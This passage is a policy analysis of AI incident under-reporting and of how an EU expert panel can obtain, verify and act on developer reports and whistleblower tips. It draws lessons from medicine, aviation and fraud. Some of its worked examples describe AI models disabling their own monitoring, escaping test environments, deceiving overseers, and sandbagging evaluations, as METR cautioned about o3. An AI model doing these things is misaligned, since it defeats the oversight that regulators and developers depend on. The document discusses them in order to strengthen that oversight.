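Developers can often argue that an incident is not reportable, and employees have good reasons to keep quiet, so a panel will see only part of what happens. Five reports in a year could cover most of six incidents or a small fraction of sixty. No public study appears to have measured how many AI incidents go unreported. But medicine, aviation and finance have collected reports for decades, and researchers have estimated how many incidents go unreported in those fields and what increases reporting.

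### Drug side effects and bird strikes

Doctors who suspect that a medicine has harmed a patient can report it to a safety authority. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. The studies counted how many of the side effects that researchers had found through intensive data collection were missing from the official system. The median share missing was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 82% and 98%.

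Serious reactions were not consistently better reported. In general practice, the median share that went unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for serious ones, but in hospitals the median for serious reactions was 95%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. The researchers counted 674 episodes over six years, and the national monitoring programme had received reports of only 4% of them.

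The likely reason is that these systems depend on busy people who gain little by reporting and risk little by staying silent. AI law is stricter, because it requires developers to report and lets authorities fine most of them if they don't. Legal duties do bring in reports. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which compares reporting systems in nine US industries, cites an estimate that device manufacturers, who must report, submit 90% of the reports in the Food and Drug Administration's central database. But that is a share of the reports received, so manufacturers could still be leaving out most of the events that occurred. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by the expert group that Governor Newsom convened, cites evidence of low compliance even with mandatory reporting, for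 example of reactions to vaccines.

The 94% figure doesn't apply to AI, because a few dozen developers with automatic logs have little in common with a country's doctors. The finding about severity is more useful. Many of the worst incidents in medicine don't reach the authorities, so panels can't assume that the worst AI incidents will.

Reporting can also capture most incidents. Wei and Heim describe an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Most reports came through one central system, but some came through at least ten others. Air traffic staff filed 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that others had filed.

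A bird strike is easier to recognise than a drug reaction, which must explain part of the difference in reporting rates. The rest is probably because several groups can report the same strike, so it still gets reported if one of them forgets. AI law only partly provides for this. California accepts reports from the public but doesn't have to review them. Under the EU's AI Act, only the developer has to report incidents involving general-purpose models. The postponed reporting duty for high-risk systems will add a second source for some of these incidents.

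### Immunity and a neutral recipient in aviation

In 1975 the FAA set up a programme for pilots and others to report safety problems. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, it had received no reports after six months. A pilots' union told the FAA that if it wanted such a system, someone else would have to receive the information, and proposed NASA. The period without reports may have been shorter than six months, because the FAA dates the programme's start to 30 April and its agreement with NASA to 15 August.

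FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how the system works. A pilot who strays from the assigned altitude, for example, fills in a form with a strip that carries their name. NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it without keeping a copy, then deletes anything else in the report that could identify the people involved. The FAA may not use the report, or information derived from it, to penalise anyone, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. NASA passes on those reports with the names attached.

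The returned strip is valuable to the pilot. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it can still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
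- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The time limit encourages people to report before they know whether anyone else noticed. The system now receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to its newsletter, NASA's *CALLBACK*. These figures are good evidence that people are willing to report, but they don't show what share of problems people report. NASA does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, so the system is better at pointing to hazards than at establishing facts.

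Immunity and a neutral recipient seem to have produced this result together, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in lawsuits. But companies also have to believe that something useful will come of their reports. When the US rail regulator copied the aviation system, with NASA again receiving the reports, only 23 of 800 railroad companies took part, and some of those later left because they thought it was ineffective.

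In the EU, the AI Office both receives mandatory AI incident reports and enforces the rules. California separates the roles slightly. Cal OES receives the reports, but the Attorney General, who can sue for penalties, can also receive them, so a developer has little reason to see Cal OES as neutral. Neither jurisdiction promises to waive a penalty in return for a prompt report.

Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI. Developers compete hard and guard technical details, and the industry has almost no unions, which help run some of the FAA's other programmes. The FAA's waiver protects individuals whose licences the agency can suspend, but AI engineers have no licence to lose, and the fines fall on their employers. Immunity would therefore have to cover the company, which could use it to excuse carelessness.

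Wei and Heim also explain that one system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because people who expect a fine will not volunteer information. Two systems would probably work better. Developers would still have to report serious incidents and face fines for hiding them, while a body with no power to issue fines would collect voluntary reports of near misses, on conditions like the FAA's. The second system could hold much of the useful information. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm.

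### Who exposes corporate fraud

Fraud is a closer comparison in one respect, because the company often has a reason to hide it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits, removed smaller firms and weak cases, and searched the news for the rest, finding about 800 articles per case. They then identified who had started the process that exposed each case, which was not always the person the press called the whistleblower. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal rather than the employee Sherron Watkins.

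Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, the media 13%, industry regulators 13% and auditors 10%. The SEC, the US markets regulator, exposed 7%. Dyck and colleagues (2010) noted in a summary of the finished article that no single group accounted for more than 20%. The true figure for employees may be higher, because staff may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists.

The main reason for this pattern seems to be access. Employees and industry regulators come across evidence of fraud in their ordinary work, while a securities regulator has to look for it. AI has a similar mix of potential sources, including staff, victims, outside researchers and journalists, but it mostly lacks an outside group with both regular access and a duty to speak up. After a new US auditing standard in 2002 gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, their share of the cases rose from 6% to 24%. Dyck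 and colleagues found no such effect from the employee protections that Congress passed that year in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so whistleblower protection alone may not produce many disclosures. New York will require yearly audits of AI developers' protections from 2027, but these will help a panel only if it learns what the auditors find.

Frauds that employees commit against their employers come to light differently, most often through tips. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, according to Professional Security's *Fraud red flags and losses* (2026). That is almost three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method, according to CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud*. Employees sent 55% of the tips, so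 they exposed roughly a quarter of all the frauds. Customers sent 21% of the tips and vendors 11%.

The survey covers only frauds that somebody detected, and its respondents investigated the cases themselves. In these cases the employer is the victim and usually wants to hear from staff, unlike a developer whose own conduct is in question. The figures for customers and vendors are therefore more relevant to AI. They suggest that it is worth opening a reporting channel to people outside the company and making it easy to use. Online forms and email were each more common than telephone hotlines. The AI Office's online tool does much of this, but SB 53's special protection covers only certain employees.

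Even with these tips, the typical fraud in the survey lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. An AI developer may replace its leading model several times in that time.

### Paying for information

Money clearly affects whether employees come forward. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the government can receive between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. Such rewards are more likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare but only 14% in other industries. The difference remained after they controlled for several industry characteristics, though healthcare staff may still differ in ways the data did not capture.

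Successful whistleblowers under the Act collected $46.7 million on average in this sample. Rewards need to be large because whistleblowers face serious risks. In 82% of cases with a named employee, that person alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their job.

A whistleblower whose tip about securities violations leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of what the SEC collects. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records about 27,000 tips and awards of more than $60 million to 48 people. Two people sent about 12,000 of those tips, so the total is a poor measure of how much useful information arrived. The SEC also reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had waited too long to report. The same rule would suit AI, because early warnings there are much more useful than late ones.

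By August 2026, the SEC had awarded over $88 million to 25 people in the following year, according to Whistleblowers Blog, an advocacy outlet. The outlet describes the average award as the lowest ever, but its totals average about $3.5 million per person, compared with roughly $1.3 million the year before. It may mean that the typical award has shrunk while a few large ones have kept the total high.

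Neither the EU's AI Act nor SB 53 pays whistleblowers. The SEC pays them 10 to 30 percent of penalties that exceed $1 million, a rule that would work better in the EU than under SB 53. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so someone who reported a single violation would get nothing. In the EU, a €15 million fine would produce a reward of €1.5 million to €4.5 million, which could make up for the shares an engineer might lose by reporting.

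Rewards paid from fines have another weakness for a panel, because they offer nothing for information about a danger that breaks no law. Lawmakers could instead offer a fixed payment for information that an authority confirms and uses. They would also need to budget for false leads, as the SEC's experience with two prolific tipsters shows.

### Research that companies kept to themselves

Some of the most important information that companies have withheld came from their own research rather than from incidents. Bommasani and colleagues recount that tobacco companies' research confirmed that smoking was harmful, yet from 1954 manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Lawsuits eventually exposed the evidence and led to a settlement in 1998, decades after the companies could have warned smokers.

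The energy industry behaved similarly. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled future global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative. In 1980, the American Petroleum Institute, an industry group, published an optimistic booklet about fossil fuels. Six months earlier, its own task force had heard that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

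A duty to report incidents would have revealed none of this, because the tobacco and oil companies were hiding research results. The AI equivalent might be an internal study showing that a new training method makes models harder to monitor. AI law goes further here than the law those companies faced at the time, because the AI Office can request information and California receives risk summaries. But the Office has to know what to ask for, and the developers write the summaries.

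Bommasani and colleagues do not claim that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco and oil companies. The tobacco and oil cases also cannot show how common concealment is, because they include only concealment that was later discovered.

Their third case, the early internet, had a problem that better reporting would not have solved. In 1988 a graduate student released a program, now known as the Morris worm, that spread to between 5% and 10% of all internet-connected computers within a day. Researchers had pointed out the kind of weaknesses it exploited long before, but policymakers dealt with individual incidents and left the underlying flaws in place.

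### First calculation: from 100 incidents to 19 reports

An incident has to pass four steps before a panel can read the developer's report of it. Someone must detect it, it must fit the legal definition, the developer must accept that it does, and the report must get from the authority to the panel. The shares in this table are invented, and each applies only to the incidents that passed the previous step.

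| Step | Invented share | Left from 100 incidents | Reform that would raise the share | Reports reaching the panel if only this share rose to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer detects the incident | 70% | 70 | Required monitoring of models during tests | 24 |
| It fits the legal definition | 60% | 42 | A definition based on what the model did, not on the harm | 28 |
| The developer classes it as reportable | 50% | 21 | Clearer criteria, spot checks of records and higher fines | 34 |
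| The report reaches the panel | 90% | 19 | A legal right for the panel to see reports | 19, as the share is already 90% |

Multiplying the four shares gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.189, or about 19 reports for every 100 incidents. More than four-fifths of incidents go unreported, even though each step keeps at least half. Improving the weakest step, which in this example is the developer's decision about what to report, offers the largest gain. Even if all four shares were 90%, only about 66 of every 100 incidents would be reported.

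The real shares could be much lower. If AI incidents resembled those in the hospital study, and the law covered only harmful ones, the second share would be about 18% and six reports would arrive. For Californian reports, the fourth share is currently zero, because no expert panel is allowed to see them. Until that changes, improving the other three steps would help a panel only by making the state's yearly summary more complete.

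Good evidence shows that companies use vague definitions to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe how US carmakers responded when it was unclear which documents about safety defects they had to hand over. The carmakers denied that defects existed, gave regulators confusing answers and argued that the problems were unrelated to safety. One of them later recalled cars for the same problems. Precise rules can fail too. Some US states did not require companies to report thefts of encrypted data, and companies then did not report thefts in which the encryption key was also stolen. In states that closed this loophole, consumers' complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

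A reform can also affect more than one step. Higher fines may persuade developers to class more incidents as reportable, but Wei and Heim warn that companies that fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. The fines would then raise the third share but lower the first. A lawmaker who raises fines should therefore also require developers to monitor tests and keep the logs.

In the same example, the developer knows about 51 of the 81 incidents that never reach the panel. If whistleblowers at the company reported one in five of those, the panel would hear of about ten more incidents. Employees could do little about the other 30, because nobody at the company noticed them. For those, the panel needs reports from victims and outside researchers, who were the first to reveal several of the 2026 incidents.

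### Second calculation: estimating the total from two lists

The first calculation needs shares that nobody knows. A second method, capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count animals, needs only two lists of incidents from different sources. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that developers report 12 incidents in a year, outsiders find 10, and 4 are on both lists.

The two lists together contain 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different incidents. To estimate how many are on neither, start with the 12 that developers reported. Outsiders found 4 of these, or a third. If outsiders also found a third of *all* incidents, the 10 they found must be a third of the total, and the total is 30. As a formula:

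total ≈ (developers' list × outsiders' list) ÷ incidents on both = 12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30

About 12 incidents would then be missing from both lists. With so few incidents, the result is very rough. If 3 incidents had been on both lists, the estimated total would be 40, and with 5 it would be 24. A panel should give a range and treat it as an indication of scale.

The method assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. This is probably false for AI. A break-in that disrupts a well-known company is hard for the developer to hide and easy for outsiders to spot, so it tends to appear on both lists, while a quiet intrusion into a little-used server may appear on neither. The prominent incidents increase the overlap and make outsiders look better at finding incidents than they are, so the estimate comes out too low.

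Splitting the same numbers by prominence shows how large the error can be:

| | Developers' list | Outsiders' list | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent incidents | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 × 3 ÷ 3 = 4 |
| Quiet incidents | 8 | 7 | 1 | 8 × 7 ÷ 1 = 56 |
| All incidents, estimated separately | 12 | 10 | 4 | 4 + 56 = 60 |

The total is now 60, twice the first estimate. This figure depends heavily on the single quiet incident that appears on both lists. If there were two such incidents, the estimate for quiet ones would fall to 28. But the first estimate was clearly too low, which is a good reason to treat 30 as a minimum.

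The lists can also influence each other. The EU's Code of Practice tells developers to search press reports and social media for incidents, and researchers read developers' announcements. Both practices increase the overlap, which lowers the estimate. To limit this, whoever keeps the lists should record how each source first learned of an incident and count only independent discoveries.

Other errors make the estimate too high by shrinking the overlap between the lists. This happens if one list describes an incident so vaguely that nobody recognises it on the other, or if developers don't report incidents that outsiders have already published, perhaps because they see no point in reporting them again. Someone also has to split any report that covers several incidents before counting.

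Some incidents could never appear on an outsider's list. For example, a model that deceives its overseers inside a company's own network leaves no trace on anyone else's servers. The estimate covers only the kinds of incident that both sources have some chance of finding.

The AI Office is best placed to do this calculation, because it receives developers' reports and can collect a second list from victims, researchers and tips. California's anonymised yearly summary will not be enough, because matching incidents between two lists requires knowing what each incident was.

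### Searching some records more thoroughly

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate how much fraud normally goes unnoticed. About a fifth of large listed US companies were Andersen's clients in 2001. After Enron's downfall, these companies had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors examined them much more closely.

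The researchers looked only at frauds that had begun before the scandal, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred them. They compared how often such frauds came to light at Andersen's former clients and at other companies. As an invented example, suppose fraud was found at 3% of the former clients and 1% of the other companies. If both groups had been equally dishonest, normal scrutiny would have caught at most a third of all frauds, because even close scrutiny misses some.

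Their best estimate was about a third, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. The estimate depends on Andersen's clients having been no more dishonest than other companies. The researchers cite earlier studies that support this assumption, and they tested it again on their own data.

The attention on OpenAI since July 2026 cannot serve the same purpose, because nobody knows whether other developers had as many incidents to find. For a fairer comparison, the AI Office could pick a random sample of a developer's test runs, have specialists search the complete logs for incidents, and count how many of those the developer had already reported. The Office would have to choose the runs itself, and only after the developer's reporting deadline had passed.

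## How a panel can obtain, check and act on a report

Reports from developers and employees in the EU go to the AI Office, and the scientific panel may never hear of them. A few articles of the AI Act and two Commission regulations determine what the panel can ask for and what happens when it issues an alert.

### What the panel has a right to see

The panel has no right to see incident reports or whistleblower tips. The European Commission's 2025 regulation on the panel lets it ask the Commission to obtain documents from a developer, but contains no procedure for getting documents the AI Office already has. The Act's confidentiality article, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. It doesn't give the panel access to reports, but it also doesn't forbid the AI Office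 to share them with members.

The panel therefore sees what the AI Office chooses to share. Members contributed questions to the requests for information sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, but the European Commission does not mention whether members will read the companies' answers.

Whistleblower tips are even harder for a panel to obtain. Pingen notes that the AI Office limits which of its own staff can see them. The Office also needs the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties, and a cautious official would probably treat panel members as third parties.

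Article 55 requires developers to document serious incidents, and the Commission can demand that documentation. The panel could therefore ask the Commission to get the developer's own copy of an incident report, even if the AI Office won't share the one in its files. This doesn't work for tips, because the developer doesn't have them.

The panel can also collect evidence itself. If at least three members want a hearing with outsiders, the chair may ask the panel's secretariat to organise one. The secretariat must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded, so a hearing suits a victim or an outside evaluator much better than an anonymous employee. An employee who writes privately to a panel member may lose legal protection, because the member is not an authority that receives reports under the Whistleblower Directive. The member should direct the employee to the AI Office's whistleblower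 tool and to a lawyer before accepting any documents.

### How the panel asks for more

A formal request for a developer's documents goes through six steps.

1. *A rapporteur.* Only a rapporteur, the member in charge of a task, can make the request. The Commission appoints rapporteurs in consultation with the chair.
2. *Support from a third of the members.* With 60 members, the rapporteur needs 20 to agree.
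3. *A justification.* The rapporteur must show that a refusal would prevent them from doing the task, and that the request covers no more than the task needs.
4. *The AI Office's decision.* The Office has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it asks the rapporteur for more information, the two weeks don't start until it has a complete request. It must give reasons for a refusal.
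5. *The developer's answer.* If the AI Office agrees, the Commission may send the developer a request for information with a deadline and a warning about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, a developer's lawyers may answer for it, but the company remains responsible for what they supply.
6. *Access to the answer.* Only the rapporteur and the contributors, normally two, may read the documents, through a secure system and for a limited time. The rapporteur must first promise to use them only for the stated purpose and explain how they will keep them confidential. The AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk.

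The first step could be a serious obstacle. Members can start work on an alert whenever they like, but the regulation says only that the Commission "may" appoint a rapporteur for each task. If it doesn't appoint one for work the members started themselves, nobody can make the request. The panel should settle this with the AI Office before an urgent case arises.

The Act also appears to contain a drafting error. Article 91 refers to the panel's tasks "under Article 68(2)", but that paragraph sets the criteria for choosing experts, and Article 68(3) lists the tasks. The intention is clear, but a developer that wants to delay might raise the point.

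### Sending a qualified alert

Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel needs reason to suspect either a concrete risk at EU level or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category before it can issue an alert. A tip that a model keeps escaping from its test environment would support an alert about a concrete risk. A leaked figure for the computing power used in training would support an alert about the model's category, and is easier to check than the tip.

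An alert about a concrete risk can also lead to tests of the model. The AI Office can evaluate a model to check a developer's compliance only after finding the developer's documents and answers insufficient. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, this condition does not apply to evaluations that investigate systemic risks, and the article specifically mentions alerts about concrete risks as a reason for such an evaluation. The model must already be in the systemic-risk category, so an alert about a model outside it should, if possible, argue both that the model poses a concrete risk and that it belongs in the category.

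A simple majority of the members must support the alert, which means 31 votes on a panel of 60. If the evidence came through a request for information, normally only three members have read it, so at least 28 votes must come from members who rely on their colleagues' account. The rapporteur can reduce this problem by stating in the original request that the information will also be used to brief all members, though the AI Office might object.

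The AI Office must decide within two weeks of receiving a complete alert whether to request information, evaluate the model or require the developer to take measures. It must inform the AI Board before it acts. The secretariat then appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise the Commission on the measures.

The AI Office can also close the alert. It has to explain why it refuses a request for information, but the regulation does not expressly require it to give reasons for closing an alert or to notify the Board. The European Commission's *Recital 163* describes alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but recitals only explain a law, and under Article 90 the Commission "may" use its powers. The panel should ask for written reasons whenever the AI Office closes an alert, so that members can answer them if new evidence arrives.

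In an urgent case, the panel should usually send an alert without making a request first. Starting with a request could delay the AI Office's decision by nine weeks in total: two for the Office to approve the request, three for the developer to answer, two for the panel to read the answer and vote, and two for the Office to consider the alert. An immediate alert needs 11 more supporters than a request, but it could get a decision in two weeks, and the AI Office could then demand the documents itself.

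An alert will also be more useful if it identifies a rule that the developer seems to have broken. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission order urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission can do this only if there is both a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement.

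Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts during the year before it gained its full powers in August 2026. But it didn't appoint the panel until June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for the first ten months.

The table shows where the panel depends on the Commission or its AI Office, and where it depends on the developer.

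| Step | Dependence on the AI Office | Dependence on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about an incident report | Decides whether to share it | Decides whether to file it and what to write |
| Learning about a tip | Decides whether to share it | None |
| Holding a hearing | Helps run the secretariat that organises it | Only if the developer is a witness |
| Appointing a rapporteur | The Commission decides, after consulting the chair | None |
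| Getting a third of the members to support a request | None | None |
| Sending the request | Can refuse | None |
| Getting an answer | Sets the deadline and can pursue fines | Finds and supplies the documents |
| Reading the answer | Provides access and can refuse it | None |
| Voting on an alert | None | None |
| Acting on the alert | Decides whether to act | None |
| Testing the model | Orders the evaluation and chooses the experts | Provides the model and the access |

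The panel controls only its two votes. The AI Office has more control over the procedure than the developer does, but the developer creates or keeps most of the evidence, so checking that evidence is essential.

### Comparing a report with other evidence

A report usually contains several claims, and the panel should check each one separately. For example, someone might report that a model disabled its monitoring on 14 May, that managers knew, and that they released the model anyway. A server log could confirm the first claim without supporting the second.

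A panel can check a developer's transcript against the victim's log. The log shows when a command arrived, and the transcript should show the model sending that command at about the same time, after allowing for differences in time zones and computer clocks. If the transcript has no matching command, the developer may have supplied incomplete records, or another model may have been involved. The panel should get the log before the victim sees the developer's account, so that the victim doesn't choose extracts to fit it.

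Tests by outside evaluators can support a report, but a reassuring result may not disprove it. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) quotes METR's warning that its tests of OpenAI's o3 model were "not robust to sandbagging", meaning the model could have underperformed on purpose without METR noticing. Uuk adds that outside evaluators usually can't examine a model's internal workings. A panel should therefore ask which version the evaluators tested, what they could see and how long they had.

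The Commission can order much deeper tests. Its 2026 regulation, in force since 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, lets it request all the access the developer's employees have, including to the model's weights. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. The Commission can appoint panel members to run these tests without an open call for candidates, so members could check a report themselves. But a member who tests a model may have to give up related panel work if the Commission thinks the two roles conflict.

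A second employee helps most if they saw something the first did not. If one engineer reports a failed safety test and a colleague on the release team reports that managers removed a test from the public summary, their reports support each other more than two accounts of the same meeting would. Companies that build products on the model may also have noticed the problem, and can complain to the AI Office under their own names.

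For the Hugging Face break-in, a panel could compare OpenAI's report to the AI Office with the company's public account, the victim's logs and the work of the METR and Redwood investigators. Hjalmar Wijk, one of those investigators, is now on the panel, according to the European Commission's list. He can help his colleagues understand the investigation, but they shouldn't count his opinion as another independent source.

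### Asking for specific documents

It is better for a panel to request specific records than to ask "How do you monitor your models?", which invites a general answer that nobody can show to be false. For example, the panel could request every alert that the monitoring software raised about a named model between 1 and 14 May, and the time an employee first opened each one. The developer can then comply, admit that the records don't exist, or risk a fine for an incomplete answer.

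If the panel doesn't know which documents exist, it can first ask for a list of all tests run in a given period, including unpublished and abandoned ones. The rapporteur can then ask for the raw results of a few of them. Asking in stages also makes it easier to show that the request is proportionate, because the developer doesn't have to hand over everything at once.

The request should cover any released models involved in an incident as well as unreleased ones, because the Commission's powers over unreleased models are disputed.

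### Protecting the source

A precise question can reveal who sent a tip. If the AI Office asks a company for the results of a specific biological test a week after a tip, the company can check who opened them. EU law makes exposing the source harder to avoid, because a request for information must state its purpose and specify the information required, and the panel must show that it is asking for no more than it needs.

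The best way to protect the source is to ask a broader question, for a reason that doesn't depend on the tip. For example, the AI Office could ask for all biological test results for the developer's last three models, to check whether the public reports are complete. Sending the same question to several developers would hide the source better and might reveal the same problem at other companies. Waiting a few weeks would also help protect the source, but only makes sense if the danger isn't urgent.

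The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has long dealt with this problem, does not tell employers that it has received a concern, but it may ask them to evaluate a technical issue that someone has reported. It tries to tell the source first, so that they can object. The AI Office could also tell sources first, even anonymous ones, through the secure inbox in its whistleblower tool. This would help because a source will often know better than an official which details would identify them.

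No authority should promise absolute secrecy. The NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024) tells staff to share information about a report only with people who need it. But it allows the agency to reveal a source's identity in some cases, such as when an overriding safety issue or a court order requires it.

In the EU, sources face an additional risk if the Commission moves towards a fine. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole case file without redactions, though they aren't allowed to share the documents with the company. Under the 2026 regulation, anyone who voluntarily gives the Commission documents for the proceedings agrees to this access. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances if disclosure would do too much harm. Uuk asked for an explicit rule to keep complainants' identities confidential, mainly to protect companies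 that depend on a developer's model, but the final regulation doesn't contain one.

The AI Office should use a tip mainly to find out which documents to demand, then build its case on those documents. The developer has no right of access to the panel's internal papers, but the Commission may still disclose information it needs to prove an infringement, so panel members should leave names and other identifying details out of their notes.

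### Mistaken, stale and malicious tips

Honest employees can be wrong, especially about work outside their own team. The AI Office should ask what they saw themselves, what they heard from others, and what innocent explanations they have considered. This is easier if the office can contact them again. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Allegation Program* says the agency prefers to have a source's name and telephone number for this reason, though the AI Office can also follow up with sources through its anonymous inbox.

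When a tip may be out of date, the most useful details are the date and the exact model version. Before raising an alert about a current danger, a panel needs to know that the developer has not replaced the model or fixed the fault since the source last saw it.

A malicious tip might come from a competitor, an investor who profits if the company's value falls, or a former colleague with a grudge. A bad motive is a reason to check a tip more carefully, but it does not make the tip false. Forged documents are a bigger problem now that an AI model can write a convincing transcript in seconds. The AI Office can guard against them by asking the developer for the original records without showing it the source's copy. If the developer's version differs, a third record, such as a victim's log, may show which one is genuine.

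An unproven earlier tip is not a good reason to dismiss a new one. POGO, a group that monitors the US government, told the NRC that it had heard of staff using earlier unproven reports to discredit new ones, even when the new source had information the earlier investigation had not covered. The AI Office should therefore record why it closed each tip and which claims it could not check. Article 78 requires it to delete data it no longer needs, so it should decide early whether it needs those records to compare with later tips.

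When a report raises a significant and urgent safety concern, the NRC immediately asks the company to investigate and fix the problem. It aims to finish simpler cases without suspected wrongdoing within six months. Six months would be too slow for most AI risks, since a developer may release several new models in that time.

### How much one tip should count

Suppose a panel wants to know whether a model regularly disables its own monitoring. The numbers here are invented. Based on experience with similar models, the panel's members put the chance at 5%. An employee then reports having seen it happen. The panel judges that such a report is 15 times more likely if the model regularly disables its monitoring than if it doesn't, which makes the likelihood ratio 15.

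The calculation is easiest with odds. A chance of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. To take account of new evidence, multiply the odds by its likelihood ratio:

- After the tip, the odds are 15 to 19, and the probability is 15 ÷ (15 + 19), or about 44%.
- The panel then obtains an independent server log that is 5 times likelier if the danger is real. The odds become 75 to 19, and the probability is 75 ÷ (75 + 19), or about 80%.

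The same result may be easier to see if you imagine 10,000 similar cases. The percentages in this table are one set that gives the ratios of 15 and 5.

| Cases | Danger is real | Danger is not real | Share in which it is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| A tip arrives (60% of real dangers, 4% of false ones) | 300 | 380 | 44% |
| The log also supports it (50% and 10% of the remaining cases) | 150 | 38 | 80% |

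Even after a panel receives a tip that is much more likely if the danger is real, the danger is still slightly more likely to be false than real. Far more possible dangers are false than real to begin with, so even if only a small share of the false ones lead to tips, there will be many false tips.

Suppose a second tip arrives from a colleague who is only repeating what the first employee told them. This tip would be just as likely to arrive whether or not the first employee was right, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 44%. If the panel treated the tip as independent, it would multiply the odds by 15 again and wrongly raise the probability to 92%. A tip from a colleague who had seen part of the same evidence might have a ratio of 2, which would raise the probability from 44% to about 61%. The AI Office should therefore ask every source how they learned what they report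 and whom they have discussed it with.

A log with no sign of the problem should also lower the panel's estimate. In the table, the log fails to support the tip in 150 cases with a real danger and 342 without one, so the probability of a real danger falls from 44% to about 30%. That is still six times the starting figure, because the log misses half of the real dangers. A panel that dropped the case at this point would give too much weight to one negative result.

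The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. If members had started at 1%, the tip would raise the probability to only 13%, and the tip and log together would raise it to 43%. If they had started at 20%, the tip would raise it to 79%, and both together to 95%. The likelihood ratios are also estimates, so members should try several plausible values and see whether their decision changes.

The Act does not give a probability for "reason to suspect", but 44% should be more than enough. For a danger that could kill many people, even 13% would probably justify an alert, because an alert only starts an investigation. A fine or a ban on a model should require much stronger evidence.

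### Compulsory evidence without a panel

A government can demand evidence from AI companies without an expert panel or a law written for AI, as the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has done. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

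Testimony is useful because investigators can follow up immediately on a vague answer. But the FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, so its investigation will probably focus on what companies told consumers. The FTC could therefore miss a dangerous model that a company described honestly. The agency also has no standing group of AI experts like the EU panel to help it decide which technical records to demand.

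The EU might be able to use some of this evidence. Article 78 allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have a suitable confidentiality agreement with it. The AI Office would still have to decide whether the panel could see the American documents.

### Whether panels should have direct access

The best argument for direct access is that the panel is supposed to notice what the AI Office has missed, which it can't do reliably if the Office chooses which reports the panel sees. An official might close an incident report as minor because the model did no damage, while a specialist would recognise a behaviour that had appeared in two other companies' models. If the panel received only the reports the Office considers important, it would miss that pattern.

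More readers could also help an office that is short of staff. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, noted criticism of the pace and resourcing of the Act's enforcement. The law already lets the Commission appoint panel members to test a model, which may give them access to its weights. Weights are far more valuable to a thief than most incident reports, so it is hard to see why the same people shouldn't read a short account of what the model did.

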